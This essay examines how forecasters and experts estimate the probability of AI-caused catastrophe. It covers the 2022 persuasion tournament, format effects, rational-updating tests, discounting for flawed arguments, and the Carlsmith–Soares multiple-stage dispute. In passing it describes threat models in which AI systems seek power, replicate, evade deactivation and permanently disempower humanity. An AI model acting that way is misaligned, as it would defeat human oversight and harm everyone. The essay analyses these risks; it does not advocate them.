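Grilo's data come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as participants. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, debated their forecasts and wrote up the strongest arguments for their team's median and for higher and lower numbers.

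Paying people for accuracy is hard when the answer won't be known until 2100, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call "slow accuracy feedback" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Most of the tournament's prize money therefore rewarded other things. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, participants could earn money by persuading others with their arguments, correctly forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correctly guessing what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that won't be settled in their lifetimes. But if the other participants share a mistake, a forecaster earns more by predicting the mistake than by avoiding it.

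The median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The two groups were proportionally closer on catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 9% and 20%.

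These medians don't show most of the disagreement. When the annual risks Grilo reports are converted into total risks through 2100, the middle 90% of nonzero answers about AI extinction range from about one in a million to about 37%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents updating on evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when feedback that could embarrass them is a long way off. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how much AI risk other people would predict.

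Misjudging other people's answers is clearly an error, because the organizers could check what those people answered. The pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence of overconfidence. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give an extreme estimate for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024, even if she were not overconfident.

The tournament also had more ordinary problems. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Participants who replied there complained of slow feedback, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One wished for calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread.

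The institute's later project with 22 skeptics and concerned participants addressed some of these complaints. The two groups of 11 spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on reading, online discussion and video calls. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. They forecast existential catastrophe, which here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

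| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

Even the concerned group's small shift is weak evidence of persuasion. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Yet both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

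At least one of the two groups' medians, 0.12% and 20%, must be far in odds from the probability that the shared evidence supports, because the odds differ by a factor of about 208. If that probability were 1.7%, the midpoint in log-odds, each median would be off by a factor of about 14. If it were anything else, at least one median would be off by more.

The arithmetic doesn't show which group is wrong or give any reason to think the truth lies between them. The organizers also chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much informed people disagree in general. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and report an average estimate of 17% among the experts for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The experts were all highly concerned about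 AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so the researchers say they can't separate differences in risk assessment from differences in training or forecasting skill.

Disagreement can last even when everyone reasons well. Two rational people with the same evidence will reach the same probability only if they started from the same one. According to the institute, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences could keep the two groups far apart even after eight weeks of reading the same papers.

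In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates of risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Evidence about AI alone does not easily explain this pattern. These participants may have good reason to think civilization is fragile, or they may just be more pessimistic. In either case, their AI estimates partly reflect a general view of the world, which arguments about AI are unlikely to change.

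### The same people, asked in a different form

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give each risk as "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate shrank by a factor of 600,000 even though the respondents had learned nothing about AI in between.

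The follow-up made two changes at once, showing respondents examples of very small probabilities and asking them to answer in odds rather than percentages. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought the odds format would have a large effect even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the rare events to account for most of the effect, and suggested an experiment in which some people would see those events as percentages while others would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events.

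This is strong evidence that the typical respondent had no settled probability in mind. Someone who firmly believed that the risk was 2% would have written "1 in 50" in the follow-up, whatever the examples. The lower answer isn't necessarily better. The percentage format makes it awkward to express anything below 1%, but a list that includes lightning and future presidents encourages people to write a very large denominator. The respondents weren't necessarily overprecise, since nobody asked them how sure they were. Readers are more clearly mistaken if they treat the 2% as a firm public belief.

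Results also vary widely between surveys of different people. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which US respondents gave a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The two surveys drew on different populations, so wording alone may not explain the gap between 2% and 15%.

Whether experts are as easily influenced is an open question. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already considered their views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that even a much smaller effect would still be large. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become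 about 1 in 260,000.

The experts also saw potential anchors in the tournament's background material on AI, which listed earlier forecasts and surveys. By one reader's count, four of the seven figures in it were 5%. None was higher than 10%. The list may have raised some experts' estimates and lowered others', but we can't tell by how much without a comparison group who hadn't seen it.

AI researchers' answers show a smaller inconsistency. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI drew 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, and randomly assigned them different versions of the question. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among those asked about the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median answer was 10%.

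The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Presumably the mention of losing control made respondents think of a scenario that the general question did not. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of about 14%, so a minority gave very high answers. The response rate was 15%, so any of these figures could also be off if researchers who worry about AI were more or less likely to reply than others.

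A factor of two is tiny compared with 600,000, but that doesn't show that experts resist the larger effect, because the researchers were given different descriptions of the danger but all answered in percentages. A direct test would be to ask AI experts for their estimates in both formats, with and without the examples.

### Changes that could have been foreseen

People should revise their estimates when they learn something, but rational revisions have to follow certain rules. These rules apply even if nobody ever finds out whether the estimates were right.

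To be consistent, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They would therefore have to lower it to about 0.09% if it didn't.

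Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), developed a test based on how much people's beliefs move. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the two are linked:

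expected total movement = initial uncertainty − expected final uncertainty

Suppose someone starts at 10%, so her initial uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she learns the truth all at once, she has a 10% chance of moving up by 0.9 and a 90% chance of moving down by 0.1. Her expected movement is therefore 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, the same as her initial uncertainty. Learning the truth gradually doesn't change the expected total, because expected movement equals the expected drop in uncertainty at every step.

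Now suppose she reads an alarming paper, raises her estimate to 40%, and lowers it back to 10% a month later. Each change contributes 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.18. Her estimate has already moved twice as much as she should have expected before the question was resolved, and she is no more certain of the answer. One episode may be bad luck, since a rational person can encounter misleading evidence. If she does this on question after question, she is probably reacting too strongly to whatever she has just read.

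Published estimates of AI risk haven't moved enough to fail this test. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek power, put the risk of existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. A change from 5% to 10% counts as 0.0025 of movement, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.0475. The concerned group's median fell by the same five points in eight weeks, starting from a higher uncertainty. A median can stay the same while individual estimates change a lot, so a proper test would need each person's estimates over several years. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because people who follow the same news tend to change their estimates together.

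Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes a different failure. Seeing recent AI systems at work made the danger feel more real to him, though his explicit view had already anticipated such progress. He argues that people who can foresee being much more worried once they see powerful AI should be more worried now.

A low estimate limits how likely a person can think she is to adopt a much higher one later. If a rational person gives catastrophe a probability of p, she can give at most a p/q chance to ever reaching a higher probability q, because otherwise her expected future estimate would exceed p. Someone at the skeptics' final median of 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the next decade of AI progress will raise her estimate to 20%, her estimate today should be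 at least 2%.

The rule applies to very high estimates too. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 99.99%, as Yampolskiy does, can assign at most a 1 in 5,000 chance to ever lowering that estimate to 50%. He has said that his argument might contain a mistake, but he would have to think there is no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that someone will find a mistake that serious and convince him of it.

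Unlike the other signs, this one lets people check their own estimates without waiting for an outcome or consulting anyone who disagrees. But it only shows that two beliefs are inconsistent, and the skeptic could also resolve that by deciding she had overestimated her chance of changing her mind.

However, foreseeable drift in an estimate isn't always a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and spreads the risk evenly over the period. If half that period passes without a catastrophe, she should lower her estimate for the remaining years to about 5.1%. She can rationally expect this fall, because it has about a 95% chance of happening and is balanced by a 5% chance of a catastrophe, which would raise her estimate to 100%. So a forecaster whose estimate falls slightly every uneventful year isn't necessarily correcting an earlier exaggeration.

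### Ranges that are too narrow

Overprecision is easiest to detect when people give ranges for quantities whose true values later become known. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore tested economists this way in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). The survey, which began in 1968, asks professional forecasters to assign probabilities to possible ranges for figures such as US growth and inflation. Across more than 16,000 forecasts, they were on average 53% confident of being correct but correct only 23% of the time.

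These forecasters were this overprecise even though they get regular feedback, which people who study AI risk lack. But their error rate depends on how wide they make their ranges, and people forecasting humanity's future may use much wider ranges.

Participants in the 2022 tournament were very uncertain about when humanity will go extinct. They named a year for extinction from all causes, not just AI, and gave a 90% range around it. In a write-up with the institute, Williams reports that the superforecasters' median was the year 15,000, with a range from 2250 to 1,640,000. The experts' median was 6261, with a range from 2080 to 4,750,000.

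The early ends of the ranges roughly match the groups' other answers. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of an earlier date, so the experts' range implies about a 5% chance of extinction by 2080, close to their separate estimate of 6% by 2100. The superforecasters' range implies a 5% chance by 2250. Their separate estimate of 1% by 2100 would grow to about 3% by 2250 if the annual risk were constant, which is reasonably close for a forecast over more than two centuries.

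The college graduates' answers were less coherent. Their median year of extinction was 2500, but their median estimate of the number of people yet to be born was only 9 billion. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the world would pass that number in about 70 years. One reader suggested that respondents had imagined an extinction scenario and written down a year for it, without considering how likely other dates were. This is a guess, since the survey didn't ask for reasons, but it would also explain why so many people's answers changed so much with the question's format.

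Wide ranges for a date don't show that people are appropriately unsure of a probability. Ord gives a range of 3% to 30% around his 10% estimate for AI, but no later measurement could fall inside or outside that range, because the catastrophe will either happen or not. Such a range can still be useful as a statement of how much he expects further evidence or reflection to change his mind. In that case, his estimate today should equal the average of the estimates he might later hold, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he expected to end up at either 3% or 30%, with equal probability, his estimate today should be 16.5%.

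Readers can also mistake a statistical margin for a person's uncertainty. One commenter on the institute's announcement found the tournament's 95% intervals for total extinction risk surprisingly narrow, because the upper limits were only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that the intervals were for each group's median. They show how much that median might change with a different sample of similar people, and they would shrink as more people took part, even if they were all guessing.

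## Allowing for the chance that one's own argument is wrong

People who give extreme estimates of AI catastrophe usually have an argument for them, and that argument may contain a mistake. The standard way to allow for this comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about disasters to which scientists assign tiny probabilities. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The people who wrote it can't have allowed for a mistake they don't know they made, so a reader has to do it for them:

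P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means the catastrophe happens, and A means the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the number in the report, and P(A) is the probability the reader gives to the argument being sound. P(X | not A), the fallback, is the probability the reader would give to the catastrophe if the argument were unsound.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

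### How often arguments fail

Journal retraction rates are a rough guide to how often published arguments are seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research by Cokol and colleagues (2007), who found a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many flawed papers are not retracted.

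Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, if the theory is adequate) × P(calculations)

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was flawed, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory but an incomplete model. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues use hospital records, which suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. They think it is reasonable to guess that people who assess risks make one mistake in a thousand simple calculations.

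In an argument about AI, the theory might be that capable agents seek power whatever their goals are, and the model might describe how companies would build and deploy such agents. Someone who gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the arithmetic 99% should give the whole argument about an 80% chance of being sound. Those percentages are guesses. The error rates for retractions and drug doses come from fields where other people can check the answer, so they are probably too low for arguments about superintelligence.

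Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated the risk that it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, in an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

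The safety case had a flaw. The physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but even if collisions did destroy planets, observers would only find themselves on planets that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. After correcting for it, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so we need a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong.

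For the newer Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked out what a reader would have to believe to accept the risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the second half of the formula must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Many physicists would have called 0.15% absurdly high, but Ord and colleagues wanted a reason to think so that didn't depend on the report.

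### Which estimates it changes

If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, someone who is 80% confident in the argument, and would put the chance at 10% if it failed, should estimate 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. If an argument implies a 0.01% chance, someone who is 90% confident in it, and would put the chance at 5% if it failed, should estimate 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is fifty times the original figure. With the same 90% confidence and 5% alternative, an estimate of 30% would fall only to 27.5%.

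When an argument gives a probability near 0% or 100%, almost any estimate one would fall back on if the argument were wrong lies in the direction of the middle. Doubt about the argument therefore raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues deal with low estimates, but they note that the "situation is symmetric with regard to extremely high estimates". Doubt can move a middling estimate either way, but usually not far.

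The fallback makes a large difference to both extreme estimates:

| Fallback | 99% estimate with 80% trust | 0.01% estimate with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 79.4% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 80.2% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 9.0% |

The low estimate ends up between 0.02% and 9%, almost in proportion to the fallback. The high estimate looks steadier, but the chance of avoiding doom still varies from about 3% to 21%. The formula doesn't supply the fallback, and choosing one is much the same problem as choosing an anchor. Without a fallback, the level of trust in each argument only limits the high estimate to between 79.2% and 99.2%, and the low one to between 0.009% and about 10%.

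Anyone can also run the formula backward to check a stated figure. Suppose Yampolskiy's argument makes extinction certain if it is sound, and he would still give extinction a 90% chance if it weren't. To reach 99.99% overall, he could allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is unsound. If he would instead give extinction a 10% chance without the argument, he could allow at most 1 in 9,000. Even the 1 in 1,000 limit requires his argument to be as reliable as biomedical papers would be on Cokol and colleagues' most favorable estimate, which counts only flaws bad enough for a retraction.

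Narayanan's "literally zero" would need an argument that can't be wrong, or a fallback of zero as well.

### When extreme confidence is justified

The same idea is well known from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), which separates the confidence a model gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. He imagines that the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the race should be far less sure, because political scientists, programmers and web editors all make disastrous mistakes more often than once in a billion times.

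One might object that a mistake could just as well have made the figure too low. Alexander answers that he would give the incumbent 50% before seeing any evidence, and that a flawed model gives him less reason to move away from that. If an insane man said an angel had told him the same figure, nobody would accept it just because it was as likely to be too low as too high.

Earlier that year, komponisto, a contributor to the same forum, LessWrong, had warned in *Advancing Certainty* against going too far in this direction. He objected to Yudkowsky's remark that he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto thought this made people picture a tired speaker who was bound to slip up eventually. He thought it better to picture a computer applying one's model of the world to thousands of cases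 in a few seconds, and to ask how many of its answers would be wrong.

According to komponisto, every probability, including the probability that one's model is wrong, measures the strength of the evidence. People who doubt a calculation therefore need a better reason than vague unease. "Science has been wrong before" is a weak reason, because scientists know why Kelvin was wrong and can avoid repeating his mistake.

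This is a good objection to discounting every argument by some standard amount. But people rarely have a specific reason to suspect a flaw that nobody has noticed. Scientists could learn from Kelvin's mistake only after the discovery of radioactivity, and they used the collider's safety case for years before anyone found its flaw. The failure rate of similar arguments is also a reason for doubt, even if it doesn't show where a flaw might be.

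A probability can stay very small even when there is a good deal of doubt about the argument for it. Suppose Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, and there is a 1% chance that the lottery doesn't work as advertised. It might be fixed, for instance, but Alexander points out that there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anybody else. Bob's chance is then one in a billion whether or not the lottery is honest, so allowing for that doubt doesn't change the estimate. But if there were a 1% chance that the lottery was really a raffle with 1,000 tickets, Bob's chance would rise to about 1 in 100,000.

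Well-tested physics is a harder case. A comment on komponisto's post uses the example of a marble statue that waves its hand. Physicists can calculate that the chance of this is unimaginably small, and it would be silly to raise it to 1% because people do badly on quizzes. Another commenter replied that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank, which he thought might have a chance of around one in a million. Even if the physicists were completely right about marble, the chance of seeing a statue appear to wave would still be vastly larger than the chance they calculated.

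Physicists have earned that kind of confidence through a great many successful predictions, and no argument about superintelligence has a comparable record. Someone with a very low estimate of AI catastrophe might do better to compare it with Bob's ticket. If human extinction is just one of countless possible results of advanced AI, its probability would be tiny even if her argument failed. Komponisto reasoned similarly about the collider, and thought that singling out a disaster without evidence was a greater danger than overconfidence. The dispute over whether AI catastrophe is like that is about what probability to fall back on if the argument fails. Someone with a 99.99% estimate could justify keeping it after her argument failed only if she held the opposite view, that catastrophe is nearly certain unless something prevents it.

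### Counting doubts twice, and doubting the doubts

A reader who applies the formula to an estimate that already allows for mistakes counts the same doubt twice. With 80% trust in the argument and a fallback estimate of 10%, an estimate of 99% falls to 81% after one application, 67% after two and 56% after three, without any new evidence.

Published estimates seldom make clear whether they include such an allowance, but one of the best-known does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 and mentioned two doubts about his argument as a whole. The argument described one very specific way the future could go, and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" these doubts into his numbers, so a reader who adjusts his 5% for the same two reasons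 is repeating what he did.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping one's own estimate separate from the credence one holds after considering what equally competent people think. A person might say that a claim has an 80% chance "by my lights", but that her actual credence is 60%. The first number is usually more useful to publish, because readers can combine it with other people's without counting anyone's views twice. The same practice would help with argument error. Yampolskiy admits that he might be mistaken, so his 99.99% presumably allows for that already. If so, readers shouldn't discount the figure again, though they can still ask whether he allowed enough.

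Another worry is that the doubt never ends, since an argument about argument error might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

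Being unsure how far to trust an argument isn't a reason to trust it less. If it were, each further round of doubt could take another 20% off that trust, and any estimate would eventually end up at the fallback. If someone thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely to be the right level of trust in the argument for 99% doom, a 10% fallback gives estimates of 72.3% and 90.1%. These average 81.2%, the same estimate that 80% trust gives. Another round of doubt changes the answer only if it brings a new reason to think the trust was too high or too low, which is close to what komponisto demanded.

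People can also reduce the doubt by finding more arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for doing this. According to several physical theories, any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Any that didn't could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't do. Even if they could, black holes capable of swallowing the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

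If two independent arguments each imply a 99% chance of catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 4%. If the estimate would be 10% were both to fail, together they support an estimate of about 95%, compared with 81% for one argument alone. Shared assumptions limit this gain. If all the arguments depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, adding more arguments cannot raise the estimate above about 90%.

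### Multiplying uncertain steps

Some people build their doubts into the argument by giving each step a probability. Carlsmith got his 5% estimate by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
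| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that will | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He called the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise was false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. If A stands for all six premises being true, the product is the first term of Ord and colleagues' formula, and the extra point or two is the second. His estimates imply about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so he was in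 effect using a fallback of 1% to 2% for the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he accused Carlsmith of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term Yudkowsky coined. People who commit it give each step a probability near 50% because they want to look reasonably uncertain. Whatever the argument is about, six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

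Soares found signs of the problem in his own numbers. For a three-step version of the argument, he gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he went through all six steps, he got 69%, and his actual estimate was higher than both figures.

The fallacy complicates the advice to be more moderate. Someone who gives each of six steps a 95% probability gets 74% for the conclusion. If she lowers every step to 80%, she gets 26%, and if she lowers them to 65%, she gets less than 8%. Moving each step toward 50% has turned a fairly likely conclusion into a very unlikely one.

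Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, but choosing the right ones is difficult, as a more recent dispute shows. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and listed five ways humanity might escape extinction or loss of control. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods make them safe if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that a frightening near miss leads people to shut them down, and 20% that they couldn't defeat humanity anyway. By his estimates, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

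He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it, because he had made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so isn't enough, because people seldom adjust their later estimates as much as they should for the earlier failures.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose it is equally likely that making AI safe is easy or hard. If it's easy, the two kinds of training each fail 10% of the time and the shutdown fails 20% of the time. If it's hard, the failure rates are 50%, 50% and 60%. These average to the blogger's 30%, 30% and 40%. But once ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that better methods fail too is 43%, not 30%. Calculating all the steps this way gives a risk of 5.5%, about twice his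 figure.

Harms also showed that multiplying yearly probabilities can make extinction look likely. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because that figure sounds about right for any one year, the implied chance of extinction over the century is 63%.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this criticism. He warned in his report that people may not update enough on earlier steps and that extra premises tend to lower the result, but also that using too few premises can hide how much an argument assumes. In his replies to Soares, he added that some claims do require several unlikely things, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts (someone has to build the AI, and it then has to kill everyone) and probably three.

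Soares recommended describing survival, as well as catastrophe, as a series of steps. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which together make survival 22.5% likely. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three. Someone who found both sets of numbers reasonable would assign 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, leaving 72.5% unassigned. They would still have to divide that remainder between catastrophes outside Carlsmith's six premises and survival without all of Soares's conditions.

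## What a moderated estimate should be moved toward

Anyone who moderates an estimate has to pick an anchor, the value to move it toward. "Toward the middle" suggests 50%, but there are other candidates, and the choice of anchor can affect the result more than the original estimate does. The table shows the results of moving estimates of 95% and 5% halfway, in log-odds, to each of four anchors.

| Anchor | 95% becomes | 5% becomes |
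|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.7% |

Four people who start at 95% and moderate their estimates to the same degree can end up with very different estimates if they use different anchors. One still considers a catastrophe very likely, while another puts the chance at about one in eight. An estimate of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, nearly quadruples with an anchor of 50% and falls to about a seventh with an anchor of 0.1%.

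### Why the least confident forecast isn't always 50%

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the least confident forecast, which is the average outcome. They needed a definition that would work for quantities like economic growth, which don't have fixed limits to move toward as probabilities do at 0% and 100%. For a yes-or-no event, the least confident forecast is the rate at which the event happens.

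A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 20% of days in a region will say 20% every day and be perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster can also be calibrated while saying 5% on some days and 70% on others, and the more she knows, the more her forecasts will vary. How far a forecast is from 20% therefore shows how much the forecaster claims to know. A forecast of 50% is quite bold, because it takes evidence strong enough to quadruple the usual odds of rain.

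Satopää and Ungar imagine that the average forecast for tomorrow in such a region is 30%. The usual recipe for extremizing would push this toward zero, the nearer end of the scale. But that would move it back toward the base rate of 20% and discard some of the evidence that had made the forecasters expect rain. To extremize this forecast, one has to raise it. Their formula is:

adjusted forecast = μ + α × (average forecast − μ)

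Here μ is the base rate, and α is greater than 1 for extremizing and less than 1 for moderating. With μ at 20%, an α of 2 turns the 30% forecast into 40%, and an α of 0.5 turns it into 25%. Someone who "moderated" 30% to 40% because 40% is closer to 50% would double the forecast's distance from the base rate.

Whether a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe is cautious or bold depends on the right starting point. A person who says 5% is claiming to have evidence that multiplies the odds by about 53 if the right starting point is 0.1%, but evidence that roughly halves them if it is 10%.

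Satopää and Ungar estimate μ from a set of related problems with known outcomes, which nobody has for AI catastrophe. They say the average of many forecasts on such problems would also work, but this relies on their assumption that every forecaster is calibrated. We can't assume that when the question is whether people are overconfident.

### Fifty percent and the principle of indifference

The traditional argument for 50% is the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favor one outcome over another should consider them equally likely. Either AI causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, so she should start at 50%.

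But she can divide up the future in other ways. Suppose she lists three outcomes: nobody builds a superintelligence, somebody builds a safe one, or somebody builds one that causes a catastrophe. The principle now gives catastrophe a probability of one third. If she splits the last outcome into extinction, permanent loss of control, and a huge loss of life from which humanity recovers, three of her five outcomes are catastrophes, and the principle gives 60%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

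People's actual judgments shift in much the same way. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased toward an even split over whatever events the question listed. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

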